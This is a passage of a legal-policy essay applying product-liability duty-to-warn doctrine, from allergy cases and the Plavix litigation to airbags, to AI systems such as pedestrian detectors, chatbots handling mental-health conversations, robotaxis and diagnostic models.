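| *Merrill* (1956) | 3 in 500 million packages | Impaired vision | None |
| *Wright* (1957) | 1 complaint in 220,000 jars | Recurring dermatitis | Undecided, but rarity alone is no defence |
| *Kaempfe* (1964) | 1 complaint in 150,000 units | Dermatitis that healed | None |
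| *Davis* (1968) | Under 1 in a million doses | Paralysis | Warning required |
| *Basko* (1969) | About 1 in 1,000 patients | Near-total blindness | No minimum number, and a new trial on the warnings |
| *Mountain* (1970) | 3 verified in 225 million units | Severe allergic reaction | None |

No single cut-off fits these results. Severity explains why a one-in-a-million risk of paralysis required a warning and a one-in-150,000 risk of a rash that healed did not. It doesn't explain *Merrill*, where the injury was severe but extremely rare, and the makers learned of the two similar injuries only after the lawsuit began. Most of the cases the maker won also involved cosmetics, while the two clearest rulings against a numerical minimum involved medicines.

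### Joining number and severity

The American Law Institute tried to reconcile these decisions in its Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability (1998). Comment k to section 2 keeps the rule that a substantial number of people must be allergic, but accepts that nobody can put an exact figure on "substantial". The injured person must usually show that others share the allergy. The more severe the harm, the smaller the number that a court may treat as substantial. (The Second Restatement has a different comment k, on which *Davis* and *Basko* drew. It protects sellers of unavoidably dangerous products, such as some vaccines, from strict liability if they give proper warnings.)

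Suppose a court regards paralysis as 1,000 times worse than a rash that heals. A one-in-a-million risk of paralysis would then be as serious as a one-in-1,000 risk of the rash, which is 150 times the rate in *Kaempfe*. The Institute didn't provide ratios for comparing injuries, so two courts could apply the comment to the same facts and reach different answers. The comment is still better than a number alone, because it makes a court say how serious it considers the injury.

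Courts have taken up the new comment unevenly. In *Daley v. McNeil Consumer Products* (2001), a federal judge in New York still relied on the New York Appellate Division's rule that a substantial number of people must be allergic. In *Pelman v. McDonald's* (2003), a suit over obesity, another federal judge in New York cited the new comment, but for the point that sellers needn't warn of an ingredient when both its presence and its risks are widely known. Wisconsin's highest court declined to adopt the Third Restatement's rule for defective designs when it upheld the state's Court of Appeals in the latex-glove case in 2001. That rule is a different one, but the decision shows that a state may accept parts of the Restatement and reject others. A developer who sells across the country should therefore expect some courts to give severity much more weight than others do.

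### A share or a count

"Substantial number" could mean a large share of users or a large count of people. The cases mostly use shares, since the judges in *Kaempfe* and *Mountain* compared complaints with sales. But a tiny share of a popular product's users can still be many people.

A count has an odd consequence, because a company could owe no warning in its first year and owe one in its fifth, though the product and each customer's risk had stayed the same. A share has a worse one. It would let the companies with the most customers injure the most people without warning them. Which measure makes more sense depends on what the warning costs. A warning does more good than harm when

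N × p × s × a > F + N × c

Here N is the number of users, p is the share at risk, s is the harm to each person affected and a is the chance that the warning prevents it. On the other side, F is the one-off cost of preparing the warning, and c is its cost per user, including the attention it takes away from other warnings. Dividing by N gives

p × s × a > F/N + c

Suppose that one user in 150,000 is at risk, and that a warning would prevent an average of $10,000 of harm to each user at risk. If the warning costs $100,000 to prepare and nothing per user, whether it's worth giving depends on the number of people at risk. It's worth giving once the product has 1.5 million users, because it then helps ten people. Now suppose that the warning also takes ten cents' worth of each user's attention. The benefit is less than seven cents per user, so the warning is never worth giving, however many people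 use the product, because too small a share of them is at risk.

*Mountain* objects that extra warnings weaken the others, which is an objection about c. It has some force for labels and dashboard messages, but much less for a subgroup result in the technical documents that a detector company sends to a carmaker, because engineers can search a long table and no driver has to read it. For that kind of disclosure, a count is the better measure, and the number required should be low.

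### From percentages to people at OpenAI

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that 0.07% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI called such conversations "extremely rare" and did not say how many users it had.

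Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that month that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*. Of those users, 0.07% is about 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million. Adding the two figures would double-count the people who belong to both groups. For comparison, one in 150,000, the "microscopic fraction" in *Kaempfe*, would be about 5,300 weekly users, and one in a million would be 800.

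None of this shows that ChatGPT harmed 560,000 people. Many of them would have been ill whether or not they used it, and some may have received good advice. The estimates are also uncertain, as OpenAI acknowledges, because a system that looks for rare signs will flag some people by mistake. Wrongly flagging 0.03% of all users would account for 240,000 of the 560,000.

To decide whether it owes a warning, OpenAI would need to know how often the model makes things worse for people in these groups. Its published tests don't give that rate. A new version of GPT-5, the model behind ChatGPT, behaved as intended in 92% of more than 1,000 test conversations related to mental health, up from 27% for the previous version. OpenAI chose conversations that were especially likely to go badly, so the remaining 8% shouldn't be multiplied by 560,000.

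If the model instead did serious harm to 1% of the people with signs of psychosis or mania, that would be 5,600 people a week, or about one user in 143,000. That is almost the same share as in *Kaempfe*, so a court that followed that case might find no duty to warn. Under *Davis*, a court would very probably find one, since the harm is far worse than a rash. The reasoning in *Davis* seems much better suited to a product with this many users.

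A company that discloses a rare failure should give the number of people as well as the percentage, because 0.07% sounds negligible even when it represents 560,000 people.

### From allergies to pedestrians

For a detector, the share of people at risk also depends on which population is counted. Suppose that one pedestrian in 1,000 uses a wheelchair and the detector misses 20% of wheelchair users. The missed wheelchair users are then one pedestrian in 5,000, but the relevant rate for a wheelchair user is one in five. The judges in *Davis* compared the vaccine with the natural risk for adults, not for the whole population, and the same approach here would mean using the rate among wheelchair users. The share of all pedestrians matters for estimating total harm but is of little use for estimating the danger to any one wheelchair user.

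A warning that a deodorant gives some people a rash is useful because they can stop buying it. Pedestrians can't choose which cars drive past them, so a notice to wheelchair users would prevent few injuries, and the value of *a* in the formula would be close to zero. This weakens the case for warning pedestrians, but not for telling someone who can act, such as the carmaker.

Pedestrians don't choose the detector, so its maker also can't argue that they should have tested it first. The judge in *Mountain* suggested that people with many allergies should test products on themselves before use, but a wheelchair user can't test the brakes of every approaching car. The Ninth Circuit held that neither Wyeth nor the medical society could decide for Davis that the risk was worth taking. Davis had at least chosen to go to the clinic, so it is hard to see why a detector company should have more freedom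 to decide for people who never chose its product.

The cause of the failure also differs. The Tenth Circuit denied liability in *Merrill* partly because it attributed the cause to the customer's body. A wheelchair user's body does nothing unusual when a camera points at it. The detector is meant to find people, and it has missed one. Sharma and colleagues found that detectors trained on enough examples can recognise people with mobility aids, so the weakness is in the model and its training data. The maker's right to assume a "normal user" doesn't help much here, because wheelchair users are an ordinary part of the public the system is supposed to protect. If so, the main reason for requiring a substantial number of people at risk disappears, and a much smaller number should be enough to require a warning.

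A developer could reply, with some merit, that this distinction is partly a matter of words. A missed detection requires both a weak model and someone who looks unlike the training images, just as an allergic reaction requires both a chemical and a sensitive person. The jury in the latex-glove case found the gloves defective even though the injury depended on the wearer's allergy. But there is a practical difference in what the maker can change. In *Wright*, the Second Circuit thought that a maker couldn't be required to alter a formula that was safe for the overwhelming majority. A developer can often retrain a detector to find more wheelchair users without making it worse for everyone else. To that extent, locating the fault in the model is a reason to repair it as well as disclose it.

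It is also easier to predict whom a detector will fail. Wright used Arrid for five years before it harmed her, and Kaempfe had never had an allergic reaction before. A developer doesn't need to wait for an injury to know that someone uses a wheelchair, is a child or wears reflective strips. These groups are identifiable, and the Ninth Circuit considered the duty to warn such groups clear. ChatGPT users who are becoming psychotic, and may not recognise it themselves, are not identifiable in this way, nor are pedestrians whom a detector misses for no known reason.

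An allergic customer would have been better off without the product, but a wheelchair user may be safer near a car that detects them 80% of the time than near one with no automatic braking. In its defence, the company could say that wheelchair users lose nothing the other 20% of the time, because the driver was always supposed to brake. That holds only if drivers stay as alert as they would be without the system. A driver who believes the car will brake for anyone may look away at the wrong moment, and the company can hardly expect drivers to compensate for a weakness it hasn't told them about.

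## The Plavix case: a drug that worked less well for some patients

A detector that misses a wheelchair user does harm by failing to protect them, unlike the products in the allergy cases, which hurt customers directly. The closest court case concerns Plavix, a pill that prevents blood clots but has less effect in people with certain genes. Hawaii, where many people carry those genes, sued the makers, Bristol-Myers Squibb and Sanofi, in 2014. After two trials and an appeal, the companies settled in 2025 for $700 million.

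### How the liver activates the drug

Platelets are tiny cell fragments in the blood that clump together to form clots. Doctors prescribe Plavix to stop them clumping in patients who have had a heart attack or stroke, or who have a stent, a small tube that holds an artery open. Plavix is a prodrug, which means it has no effect until the body converts it into an active form, as Justice Eddins explained in the Hawaii Supreme Court's ruling in the case, *State of Hawaiʻi v. Bristol-Myers Squibb Company* (2023). Several liver enzymes do this, and one, CYP2C19, works poorly in some people for genetic reasons.

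Everyone has two copies of the CYP2C19 gene. People with two working copies activate the drug well, those with one activate it less well, and those with none are called "poor metabolisers". Paul Gurbel, a cardiologist who testified for the State, said that 15% of Asian people have two faulty copies and 50% have one. A 1994 study found that poor metabolisers were about five times as common in Asian populations as in white ones, which would put the rate among white people at about 3%.

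Even poor metabolisers may get some benefit from Plavix. Sonia de Morais, who led the 1994 study, testified that other enzymes can help activate the drug. When Hawaii won its second trial, the Hawaii Department of the Attorney General (2024) quoted the state's lawyer as saying that many Asian people and Pacific Islanders have livers that don't activate Plavix. That overstates the evidence, which showed that many people activate less of the drug but only a few activate none.

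### Who was in the trials

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Plavix in 1997 after a trial called CAPRIE, which compared it with aspirin in about 19,000 patients. Only 5% of them were not white. The companies had promised the FDA that CAPRIE would study the effects of race, according to the Hawaii First Circuit Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Order* (2024), the state trial court's decision after the second court trial. CAPRIE found that Black, Asian and other non-white patients had more heart attacks, strokes and deaths on Plavix, with a p-value of 0.006 for the interaction between race and treatment.

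Because the companies had planned to look at race, this result is more convincing than the worst of two hundred unplanned comparisons. The investigators still urged caution, with good reason, since few of the non-white patients had peripheral artery disease, the condition for which Plavix worked best. Compared with aspirin, Plavix cut the risk by 23.7% in patients with that disease and by 7.3% in stroke patients, but raised it by 4.0% in heart attack patients. In a group split evenly among the three conditions, the average benefit would be 9%. In a group split evenly between stroke and heart attack patients, it would be less than 2%, whatever their race. The mix of illnesses could therefore explain part of the racial difference.

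The companies' published article didn't mention the difference. The companies should have reported it, with a caveat that the sample was small.

The next large trial, CURE, enrolled 12,562 patients, of whom 254 (2%) were Asian. By Gurbel's figure, about 38 of those 254 would have been poor metabolisers. If half the patients received a placebo, about 19 poor metabolisers would have taken Plavix. If one in ten of them then had a heart attack or stroke, the researchers would have had about two cases.

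But CURE also had 10,308 white patients. At a rate of 3%, about 309 of them would have been poor metabolisers, eight times as many as among the Asian patients. Laboratories had been able to test for the faulty gene since 1994, so the trial's main problem may have been missing genetic labels rather than too few patients. The street images, for which nobody recorded skin tone, had the same problem. Race was only a rough guide to who had the faulty gene, and a company that sorted patients by race alone would have missed most of the people at risk.

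### The 1998 analysis

In March 1998, nine months before Plavix went on sale, the companies pooled their early trial data and examined 469 samples. They counted a patient as a good responder if the drug reduced clumping by at least 20%. On one test, 32.2% of patients fell below that threshold, and 3.4% did not respond at all.

Other tests gave a figure of 8.5% rather than 32.2%. The companies' witness explained that the higher number included everyone who had fallen below the 20% line even once, although some of them were above it overall. A Bristol-Myers Squibb scientist called the line somewhat arbitrary, because it was not based on what happened to patients. A weak response in a laboratory test also does not mean that a patient will have a heart attack.

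Those are reasons to explain the analysis, but the companies withheld it from the FDA until 2005, when they included it in an appendix to another document. They had given it to the Swiss authorities in 1998 because Switzerland required it before approving the drug, so they evidently considered it good enough to submit when a regulator insisted.

The companies had estimated internally that Plavix worked poorly in some patients, but had little more than a suspicion about which ones. James Ashford, the judge at the second trial, held that this was enough to require a warning, because the duty to warn began when the risk became apparent, whether or not the companies had found its cause. The companies could have told doctors that the drug had little effect on platelets in some patients and that nobody yet knew why.

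### The companies' defence

In 1998 it was reasonable to think that CYP2C19 hardly mattered. A Sanofi study that November attributed 57% of the drug's processing to another enzyme, CYP3A4, which has no comparable genetic fault, and only 13% to CYP2C19. In 2003 outside researchers also thought CYP3A4 was the main enzyme. The study that persuaded the FDA to act did not appear until December 2008. It found that patients with a faulty copy of the CYP2C19 gene were three times as likely to develop a clot in their stent and had a 50% higher risk of heart attack, stroke or death.

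In March 1997, the companies had also proposed a label that listed CYP2C19 among the enzymes that process Plavix, but the FDA refused the wording. That refusal gives them limited help, because the proposed wording did not say that the drug might fail in some patients. The Hawaii Supreme Court also noted that a federal rule lets drug makers strengthen a warning without waiting for approval, and it found no clear evidence that the FDA would have rejected an earlier warning about poor responders.

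The companies' most impressive evidence was COMMIT, a trial they sponsored in China with more than 45,000 heart attack patients. Its results, published in 2005, showed that Plavix with aspirin cut the risk of serious heart events by 9%. Gurbel compared this with the 20% reduction in CURE and concluded that the drug was less than half as effective in Chinese patients. Todd Seto, a Honolulu cardiologist who testified for the companies, replied that the two trials used different methods.

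Seto's argument is stronger. If 15% of the Chinese patients got no benefit and everyone else got the full 20%, the average would still be 17%. It would fall to 9% only if the half of patients with one faulty copy also got a reduction of just 4%. Some other difference between the trials probably explains part of the gap. But COMMIT doesn't show that the drug worked for poor metabolisers either, because its result is an average for Chinese patients. That average can hide a failure in 15% of them, just as an average for white patients can hide one in 3%.

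The FDA added the gene to the label in 2009. In 2010 it required a boxed warning, the most prominent kind, which said that poor metabolisers with certain heart conditions had more heart attacks and strokes than other patients on Plavix. Researchers then disagreed about whether this was true. A 2011 analysis of 32 studies found no significant link between the gene and any important heart outcome. Gurbel objected that it included too many patients without stents, which diluted the effect. In 2015, a review of 11 such analyses reported, with limited confidence, a link between the gene and clotted stents.

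In 2016 the FDA removed the statement about heart attacks and strokes from Plavix's boxed warning. It kept the warning that the drug has a reduced effect on platelets in poor metabolisers, along with the suggestion to consider another drug for them. The change weakens the claim that the companies hid a proven danger, but it doesn't justify withholding the laboratory results, which the FDA still thinks doctors should know about.

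Many of Hawaii's doctors also carried on as before. Seto said that 70% of his patients were of Asian or Pacific Island descent and that the boxed warning hadn't changed his practice. The State's own Medicaid programme, which pays for health care for people on low incomes, kept covering Plavix without requiring a genetic test.

### Studies the companies turned down

The companies' internal records damaged them more than the medical evidence did. In May 2000, a Bristol-Myers Squibb researcher proposed a small trial to compare the drug's effect in black and white patients, but nobody ran it. A colleague had advised waiting because it might show a difference, "and then we really are in trouble".

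A committee of the two companies also declined to fund research into why aspirin fails in some people because, according to its 2001 minutes, such a study might "lead to a similar trial on clopidogrel resistance" (clopidogrel is the chemical name of Plavix). One scientist warned in 2002 that others would eventually document the problem without asking the companies' permission. The following year, an executive wrote that Sanofi still opposed further work because of the "potential negative marketing implications".

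The companies answered that they had rejected these studies for being small or badly designed, and that the committee handled only local research. They did pay for several very large trials, but Judge Ashford found that none could have shown whether poor responders had more heart attacks. He also cited a 2004 internal guide that ruled out any study based on the idea of resistance to Plavix, a rule that is hard to explain as concern about sample sizes.

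### What makes information material

In February 2021, the judge at the first trial, Dean Ochiai, ordered the companies to pay $834 million. The Hawaii Supreme Court vacated that penalty in March 2023 but upheld part of his decision.

Hawaii's consumer-protection law forbids "unfair or deceptive" business practices. An omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and the missing information is material. Information is material if it is important to consumers and therefore likely to affect their choices or behavior regarding a product.

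The test is objective, so the State doesn't have to find a patient who would have switched drugs, and a company isn't liable merely because one unusually anxious patient would have wanted to know. A regulator's opinion isn't decisive either, because "materiality is about what consumers do, not what the FDA thinks", as Eddins put it.

Judge Ochiai had settled the question before trial by summary judgment, a procedure for points on which the facts are not really in dispute. He presumed that health information was material and barred evidence of what doctors and patients did after 2010. The Supreme Court held that the companies were entitled to challenge the presumption. Patients rely on their doctors to understand drug labels, so the fact that doctors kept prescribing Plavix was some evidence of what a reasonable patient would do.

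The court was right to want that evidence, but such evidence can mislead. If doctors never mention a warning, their patients won't change their behaviour, however much the warning would have mattered to them. This was important at the second trial, where Seto and another cardiologist, John Kao, testified that they prescribed Plavix without discussing the boxed warning with their patients.

### Suppressing research as a wrong in itself

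The Hawaii Supreme Court upheld the finding that the companies had acted unfairly. It confirmed that a practice is unfair under Hawaii law if it offends public policy, is immoral or unscrupulous, or substantially injures consumers, and that any one of these is enough. The court threw out the finding of injury because it depended on whether the missing warning was material. The finding that the companies acted unfairly by refusing to investigate did not depend on the warning or on what doctors did later.

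"Preventing risks from becoming apparent for financial gain offends Hawaiʻi public policy," Eddins wrote. The court added that this holds even if the drug proves safe. The State therefore didn't need to show what the missing studies would have found, which would have been nearly impossible.

The ruling is narrower than a general duty to test. The court was describing companies that avoided investigating safety issues they already knew about, and it relied partly on federal rules that require drug makers to keep monitoring their products after approval. Federal consumer law also defines unfairness more narrowly. Since 1994, the Federal Trade Commission has had to show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury. Hawaii's court normally considers federal law in this area, but it did not address the 1994 change because neither side had raised it.

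### The second trial and the $916 million award

Judge Ashford heard the evidence that his predecessor had excluded and decided in May 2024 that the missing information was material. Plavix sales in Hawaii had fallen 20% in the two years after the boxed warning. National heart organisations had told doctors to consider genetic tests for high-risk patients. In the companies' own survey, most doctors said that if a patient tested positive, they would immediately switch the patient to another drug. Even Kao, who testified for the companies, conceded that he would discuss a positive result with the patient.

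The survey is better evidence than the sales figures. The fall in sales suggests that the warning changed what people did, but it doesn't show that the patients who stopped taking Plavix were the ones who responded poorly.

The judge then had to count the violations. The Supreme Court had said that a court might count the days an unlawful billboard was up, but might count every unlawful letter separately. He treated the labels like letters and the suppression of research like a billboard.

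| Wrong | What the judge counted | Penalty for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive labels | 834,012 prescriptions and other units sold | $1,000 | $834,012,000 |
| Suppressing research | 4,100 days, for each of the two companies | $10,000 | $82,000,000 |

The penalty depended heavily on how violations were counted. State law sets it at $500 to $10,000 per violation, so counting every prescription meant at least $417 million. The companies wanted to count only prescriptions for poor metabolisers. If those were 15% of the total, the penalty for the labels would have been about $125 million. The judge refused because patients can't know whether they are poor metabolisers without a test, so the label had misled all of them. On this reasoning, harming only a small group doesn't reduce the penalty if nobody can tell who belongs to it.

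### The free-speech suit

In January 2020, before the first trial, the companies asked a federal court to stop Hawaii's case. They argued that the State wanted to force them to publish a controversial warning that the evidence didn't support, and that the threat of large penalties would discourage them from taking part in scientific debate. They claimed that both violated their First Amendment right to free speech, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2020).

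The district court dismissed the suit without deciding whether the companies were right. It considered the state's case similar to a criminal prosecution, and federal courts generally stay out of such cases. The Ninth Circuit agreed in *Bristol-Myers Squibb Company v. Clare Connors* (2020), in an opinion by Judge Miller. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2021, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group that supported the companies.

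The companies also objected that private law firms were running the State's case for a share of the winnings. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, agreed, arguing that such lawyers earn more from a larger verdict whatever its medical consequences. Miller answered that Hawaii's attorney general had chosen to sue and that voters could hold her responsible. The fee arrangement is a fair reason to be wary of the State's more dramatic claims, but it doesn't change the contents of the companies' emails.

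Others can still make the free-speech argument. It would be strongest if the law required a developer to announce a gap that researchers still disputed, as they disputed the skin-tone gap in pedestrian detection. It would be weaker if the developer only had to report its own test results, because it could do so without endorsing any interpretation of them.

### The settlement

The companies appealed the $916 million award but settled before the court ruled. In the Hawaii Department of the Attorney General's *Settlement Agreement & Release* (2025), Bristol-Myers Squibb agreed to pay $350 million and denied any liability. The agreement doesn't require the company to change a label or carry out any research. Sanofi also agreed to pay $350 million. Governor Josh Green said in the Hawaii Department of the Attorney General's *Governor Green, Attorney General Lopez Announce $700 Million Settlement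 in Plavix Lawsuit* (2025) that the money would go into the State's general fund.

Because of the settlement, no higher court reviewed Judge Ashford's findings on materiality or on when the duty to warn began. The 2023 ruling on suppressed research carries more weight because it came from the state's highest court. West Virginia, which sued over Plavix in 2012, also settled (West Virginia Attorney General, *Settlement Agreement and Release*).

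### From drug labels to AI models

For an AI developer, the most useful part of the case is how the courts treated missing knowledge. The companies blamed incomplete science, and Judge Ashford replied that they had helped to keep it incomplete. Suppose that the fictional engineer asks to recruit 200 wheelchair users, and a manager refuses in writing because a bad result might delay the launch. That would look much like the emails about Plavix. (Whether the 2023 ruling teaches companies to test less, or to write less down, is a separate question.)

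The developer would also find it harder to argue that testing is too expensive. Gurbel said that linking a weak response to Plavix with heart attacks would take a trial with tens of thousands of patients. Measuring a detector's miss rate for wheelchair users would take only a few hundred volunteers.

Official approval would not necessarily protect the developer either. The companies argued that Hawaii's law exempted them because the FDA had approved their label. Hawaii's Supreme Court disagreed because no rule had specifically authorised them to leave out what they knew. A carmaker could expect a similar ruling if its emergency braking passed a government test with a standard dummy but it knew that the system failed for people in wheelchairs.

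Materiality is harder to apply to cars. Patients taking Plavix were both the consumers and the people at risk, so a reasonable consumer would care whether the drug worked. But the person who buys a car is usually not the wheelchair user it fails to detect. A carmaker could use sales figures to argue that a warning about this failure wouldn't change what people bought, even though most buyers would surely rather not hit anyone. A test based on consumers' choices may therefore give bystanders the least protection. The test suits chatbots better, because a person who asks one for medical advice is usually the one who suffers if the answer is wrong.

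Unlike in an ordinary lawsuit, only the attorney general or another state official can seek these penalties, and the State didn't have to name any patient for whom Plavix had not worked. Judge Ashford found that some patients had probably suffered heart attacks because the drug didn't work for them, but he held that the State didn't need to prove physical injury.

The settlement left private citizens free to bring their own claims, which would be much harder to win. A patient suing for failure to warn would have to show that a warning would have led to a different treatment, and that that treatment would have prevented the heart attack. An injured wheelchair user would have the same trouble proving causation.

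## Who can act on a warning, and when a fix is owed instead

A warning prevents an injury only if it reaches someone who can act on it. The carmaker can do the most with the fictional engineer's result, and the wheelchair user can do the least. If the detector company or the carmaker could reasonably have fixed the detector, a court may find that a warning was not enough.

### What each recipient can do

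A driver who learns that the emergency braking often misses wheelchair users can watch the road more carefully, but would have to do so all the time. The warning only helps before the driver has seen the wheelchair user, when they don't yet know it applies. It is mainly useful for stopping drivers from trusting the system too much in general, as many do. In a 2018 survey for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, nearly 80% of drivers whose cars had blind-spot monitoring either didn't know its limits or believed it could do things it couldn't, such as reliably detect passing pedestrians and cyclists.

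A robotaxi has no driver to warn, but its operator can change how the whole fleet behaves. In June 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, recalled more than 3,800 cars after at least 13 cases of cars driving into freeway construction zones, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). The problem continued, and in November California's motor vehicle department banned the cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard", according to Kelety's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo then stopped driving on freeways throughout the country and filed another recall while still working on the remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed lanes. Keeping the cars off freeways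 protected road workers immediately, without their having to know about the fault, but Waymo did this only after its home state had banned the cars from freeways there.

A doctor can use a warning about a diagnostic model if it includes the numbers. Suppose that 10% of the patients a doctor tests have cancer, and that the model correctly clears 90% of those who don't. If it misses 5% of cancers, the chance that a patient with a negative result has cancer is

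(0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.90) = 0.6%

If the model misses 20% of cancers in one subgroup, a patient in that subgroup with a negative result has a 2.4% chance of cancer, or about one in 41 instead of one in 163. A doctor might reasonably order a biopsy at the higher risk but not at the lower one. A note that the model "may be less accurate for some patients" wouldn't support that decision.

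Road workers have fewer options. They can't reasonably take off their reflective strips, because human drivers rely on the strips to see them, but their employer could park a heavy truck between the crew and the traffic.

A young child can't act on a warning, so it has to go to an adult nearby. When Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses, Atlanta's school district urged its bus drivers to take extra care, according to Education Week (2026). A driver can keep children on board until the road is clear, so the warning could protect children who never heard it.

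### A bystander's right to sue

In March 1962 Sandra Elmore and her husband bought a new Rambler station wagon. Six weeks later, with 2,751 miles on the odometer, a metal part, probably the drive shaft, fell from under the car and gouged the road. The car swerved into a vehicle belonging to Anna Waters, who had bought nothing from the maker or the dealer. Both women sued, but the trial judge ended their cases before the jury could consider them.

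In *Elmore v. American Motors Corp* (1969), the California Supreme Court held that a bystander can sue under strict liability. The Second Restatement had left the question open in 1965 because no court had yet applied strict liability for a bystander. The judges thought that bystanders should, "if anything", get more protection than buyers, since a buyer can inspect a car and choose a reputable manufacturer, but a bystander usually can't do either. The argument is even stronger for a pedestrian, who doesn't have a car body for protection.

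*Elmore* concerned a broken part, however, and gave bystanders a right to compensation rather than information. An injured wheelchair user could argue that the maker should have warned the driver or the carmaker, but it doesn't follow that the maker had to find and write to every wheelchair user in the country.

### Leaving the warning to someone else

Since a maker often can't reach the person at risk, courts sometimes let it warn someone in between. For prescription drugs this is usually the doctor, whom lawyers call a learned intermediary. A drug maker that tells doctors enough about a risk has normally met its duty to warn their patients. The rule assumes that a doctor will weigh the risk for each patient. It didn't protect Wyeth in *Davis* because a pharmacist ran the mass vaccination clinic and nobody weighed the risk for each patient.

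Suppliers of materials have a similar defence. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), a case about asbestos sold to a manufacturer, California's highest court held that a supplier can use this defence only if it adequately warned the buyer, or if the buyer already knew or should have known of the danger. The supplier must also have actually and reasonably relied on the buyer to pass the warning on. Special Electric hadn't established the defence, and the court upheld the jury's verdict against it.

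If courts treated detectors the same way, the fictional company could probably meet its duty by sending the carmaker its counts, the cut-off it used and the test conditions. The carmaker's engineers could then run the detector with their own tracker and brakes, add a radar check or postpone the launch. The company's defence would be much weaker if it knew the carmaker had ignored such warnings before. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model can also fail as an intermediary if its purchasing department files the warning away and the doctors never see it.

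### Would anyone have heeded it?

The engineering magazine In Compliance quotes comment j to section 402A, which in effect lets a seller who gives a warning assume that people will "read and heed" it. Many courts also apply this assumption in favor of injured people. If the maker gave no proper warning, these courts presume that a proper one would have worked unless the maker proves otherwise. Lawyers call this the heeding presumption.

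*Inadequate Product Warnings and Causation*, an article written while the Third Restatement was in draft, reports that most courts then presumed causation in some form. The draft would have required the injured person to prove causation. The article argues that this would give sellers too little incentive to warn about risks they can't remove.

The objection is strong when warnings help only a few people. Suppose that one driver in five reads the page about wheelchair users, that half of those remember it on the road, and that remembering it prevents half of the crashes. The warning then prevents

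0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5%

of the crashes it concerns. Out of 1,000 such crashes, it would prevent 50. Yet without the presumption hardly any of the 1,000 victims could win, because each would have to show that a warning would more likely than not have saved them. With it, most of them might win, including the 950 whom the warning wouldn't have helped. Neither result matches the harm that the missing warning caused, but the first gives the maker almost no reason to write one.

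Those percentages are invented, but research on doctors suggests that people often disregard even warnings that appear right in front of them. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed studies of computer systems that warn doctors about dangerous prescriptions. Doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the alerts. Many of those decisions were probably correct, since such systems also warn about trivial risks and about drug combinations the doctor has chosen on purpose.

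Evidence also suggests that each extra warning weakens the others. In *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue*, Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied reminders to primary-care clinicians in New York. Clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one during the same visit. At that rate, five more reminders would cut the likelihood to about a sixth of its original level (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). Visits with many reminders tend to involve sicker patients and more work, so the reminders themselves may not explain the whole drop. Still, the judge in *Mountain* seems to have been right about how people behave in worrying that a warning about a rare allergy would weaken the rest.

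### When a warning can't replace a fix

Comment j also treated a product as safe if people could use it safely by following its warning. A maker could therefore argue that a clear label excused a dangerous design. The Third Restatement rejects this argument in comment l to section 2. *Remove Child Before Washing*, an article on dangerous designs, quotes the comment at length. A warning is not "a substitute for the provision of a reasonably safe design", so a maker that can reasonably design out a risk must do so if a warning would leave much of that risk in place. If no reasonable alternative design exists, an adequate warning will normally be enough.

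In *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire v. Martinez* (1998), a mechanic had fitted a 16-inch tyre to a 16.5-inch rim after seeing a prominent label that warned against it and pictured an exploding tyre throwing a person into the air. The tyre exploded and left him with permanent brain damage. FindLaw's *New Warnings About Product Liability* reports that his lawyer argued the company should have used a safer design that other tyre makers had already adopted. The Texas Supreme Court relied on comment l and upheld the verdict in his favour despite the warning.

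If a man who read the warning and ignored it could win, a pedestrian who had no chance to read one has a stronger claim. But the claim also requires proof that a safer design was reasonable. A competitor's product is good evidence of that, so the Forester's near-perfect record with reflective clothing would count against the makers of the two cars that never slowed for the strips. A lower cut-off is a less convincing alternative, because the extra false alarms can cause rear-end crashes. Retraining on more images of wheelchair users avoids some of that trade-off, and the company has three months to try it.

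### Airbags got labels first

American airbags of the 1990s worked well for most people, but they killed some children, babies in rear-facing seats and short drivers who sat close to the wheel. Federal rules required airbags to protect an unbelted dummy the size of an average man in a 30 mph crash, so carmakers built bags that inflated very hard. That force killed people in low-speed crashes that would otherwise have caused minor injuries.

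NHTSA, the road safety regulator, began with labels, requiring new cars with airbags to carry a warning on the sun visor from September 1994. By late 1996 the bags had killed about thirty children, and the agency ordered bolder labels with pictures. In March 1997 it made it easier for carmakers to fit less forceful bags, and from January 1998 it allowed some owners to install an off switch. It did not issue a rule requiring tests with dummies representing infants, small children and small women until May 2000. Carmakers phased in the new designs from 2003 to 2006, finishing about twelve years after the first labels.

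NHTSA attributed more than 290 deaths in low-speed crashes between 1990 and 2008 to airbags. Nearly 90% of them occurred in vehicles built before 1998. That figure somewhat overstates the benefit of the redesign, because the older cars were on the road for more of that period. Parents were also moving children to the back seat, partly because of the labels and publicity.

The airbag labels had a better chance of working than a label about a pedestrian detector would, because a parent knew a child was in the car and could move them. A driver can't avoid a wheelchair user whom neither the driver nor the car has noticed. Short drivers could do less about airbags than parents could, since they had to sit close enough to reach the pedals. NHTSA estimates that frontal airbags saved more than 50,000 lives from 1987 to 2017, which was a good reason to keep them but didn't excuse leaving them dangerous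 for children.

### Duties after the sale

A company may also learn of a weakness after the cars are on the road. Under section 10 of the Third Restatement, a seller must give a warning after the sale if a reasonable person would, which depends on four conditions:

- The seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm.
- The seller can identify the people to warn and can assume that they don't know of the risk.
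- The warning can reach those people, and they can act on it.
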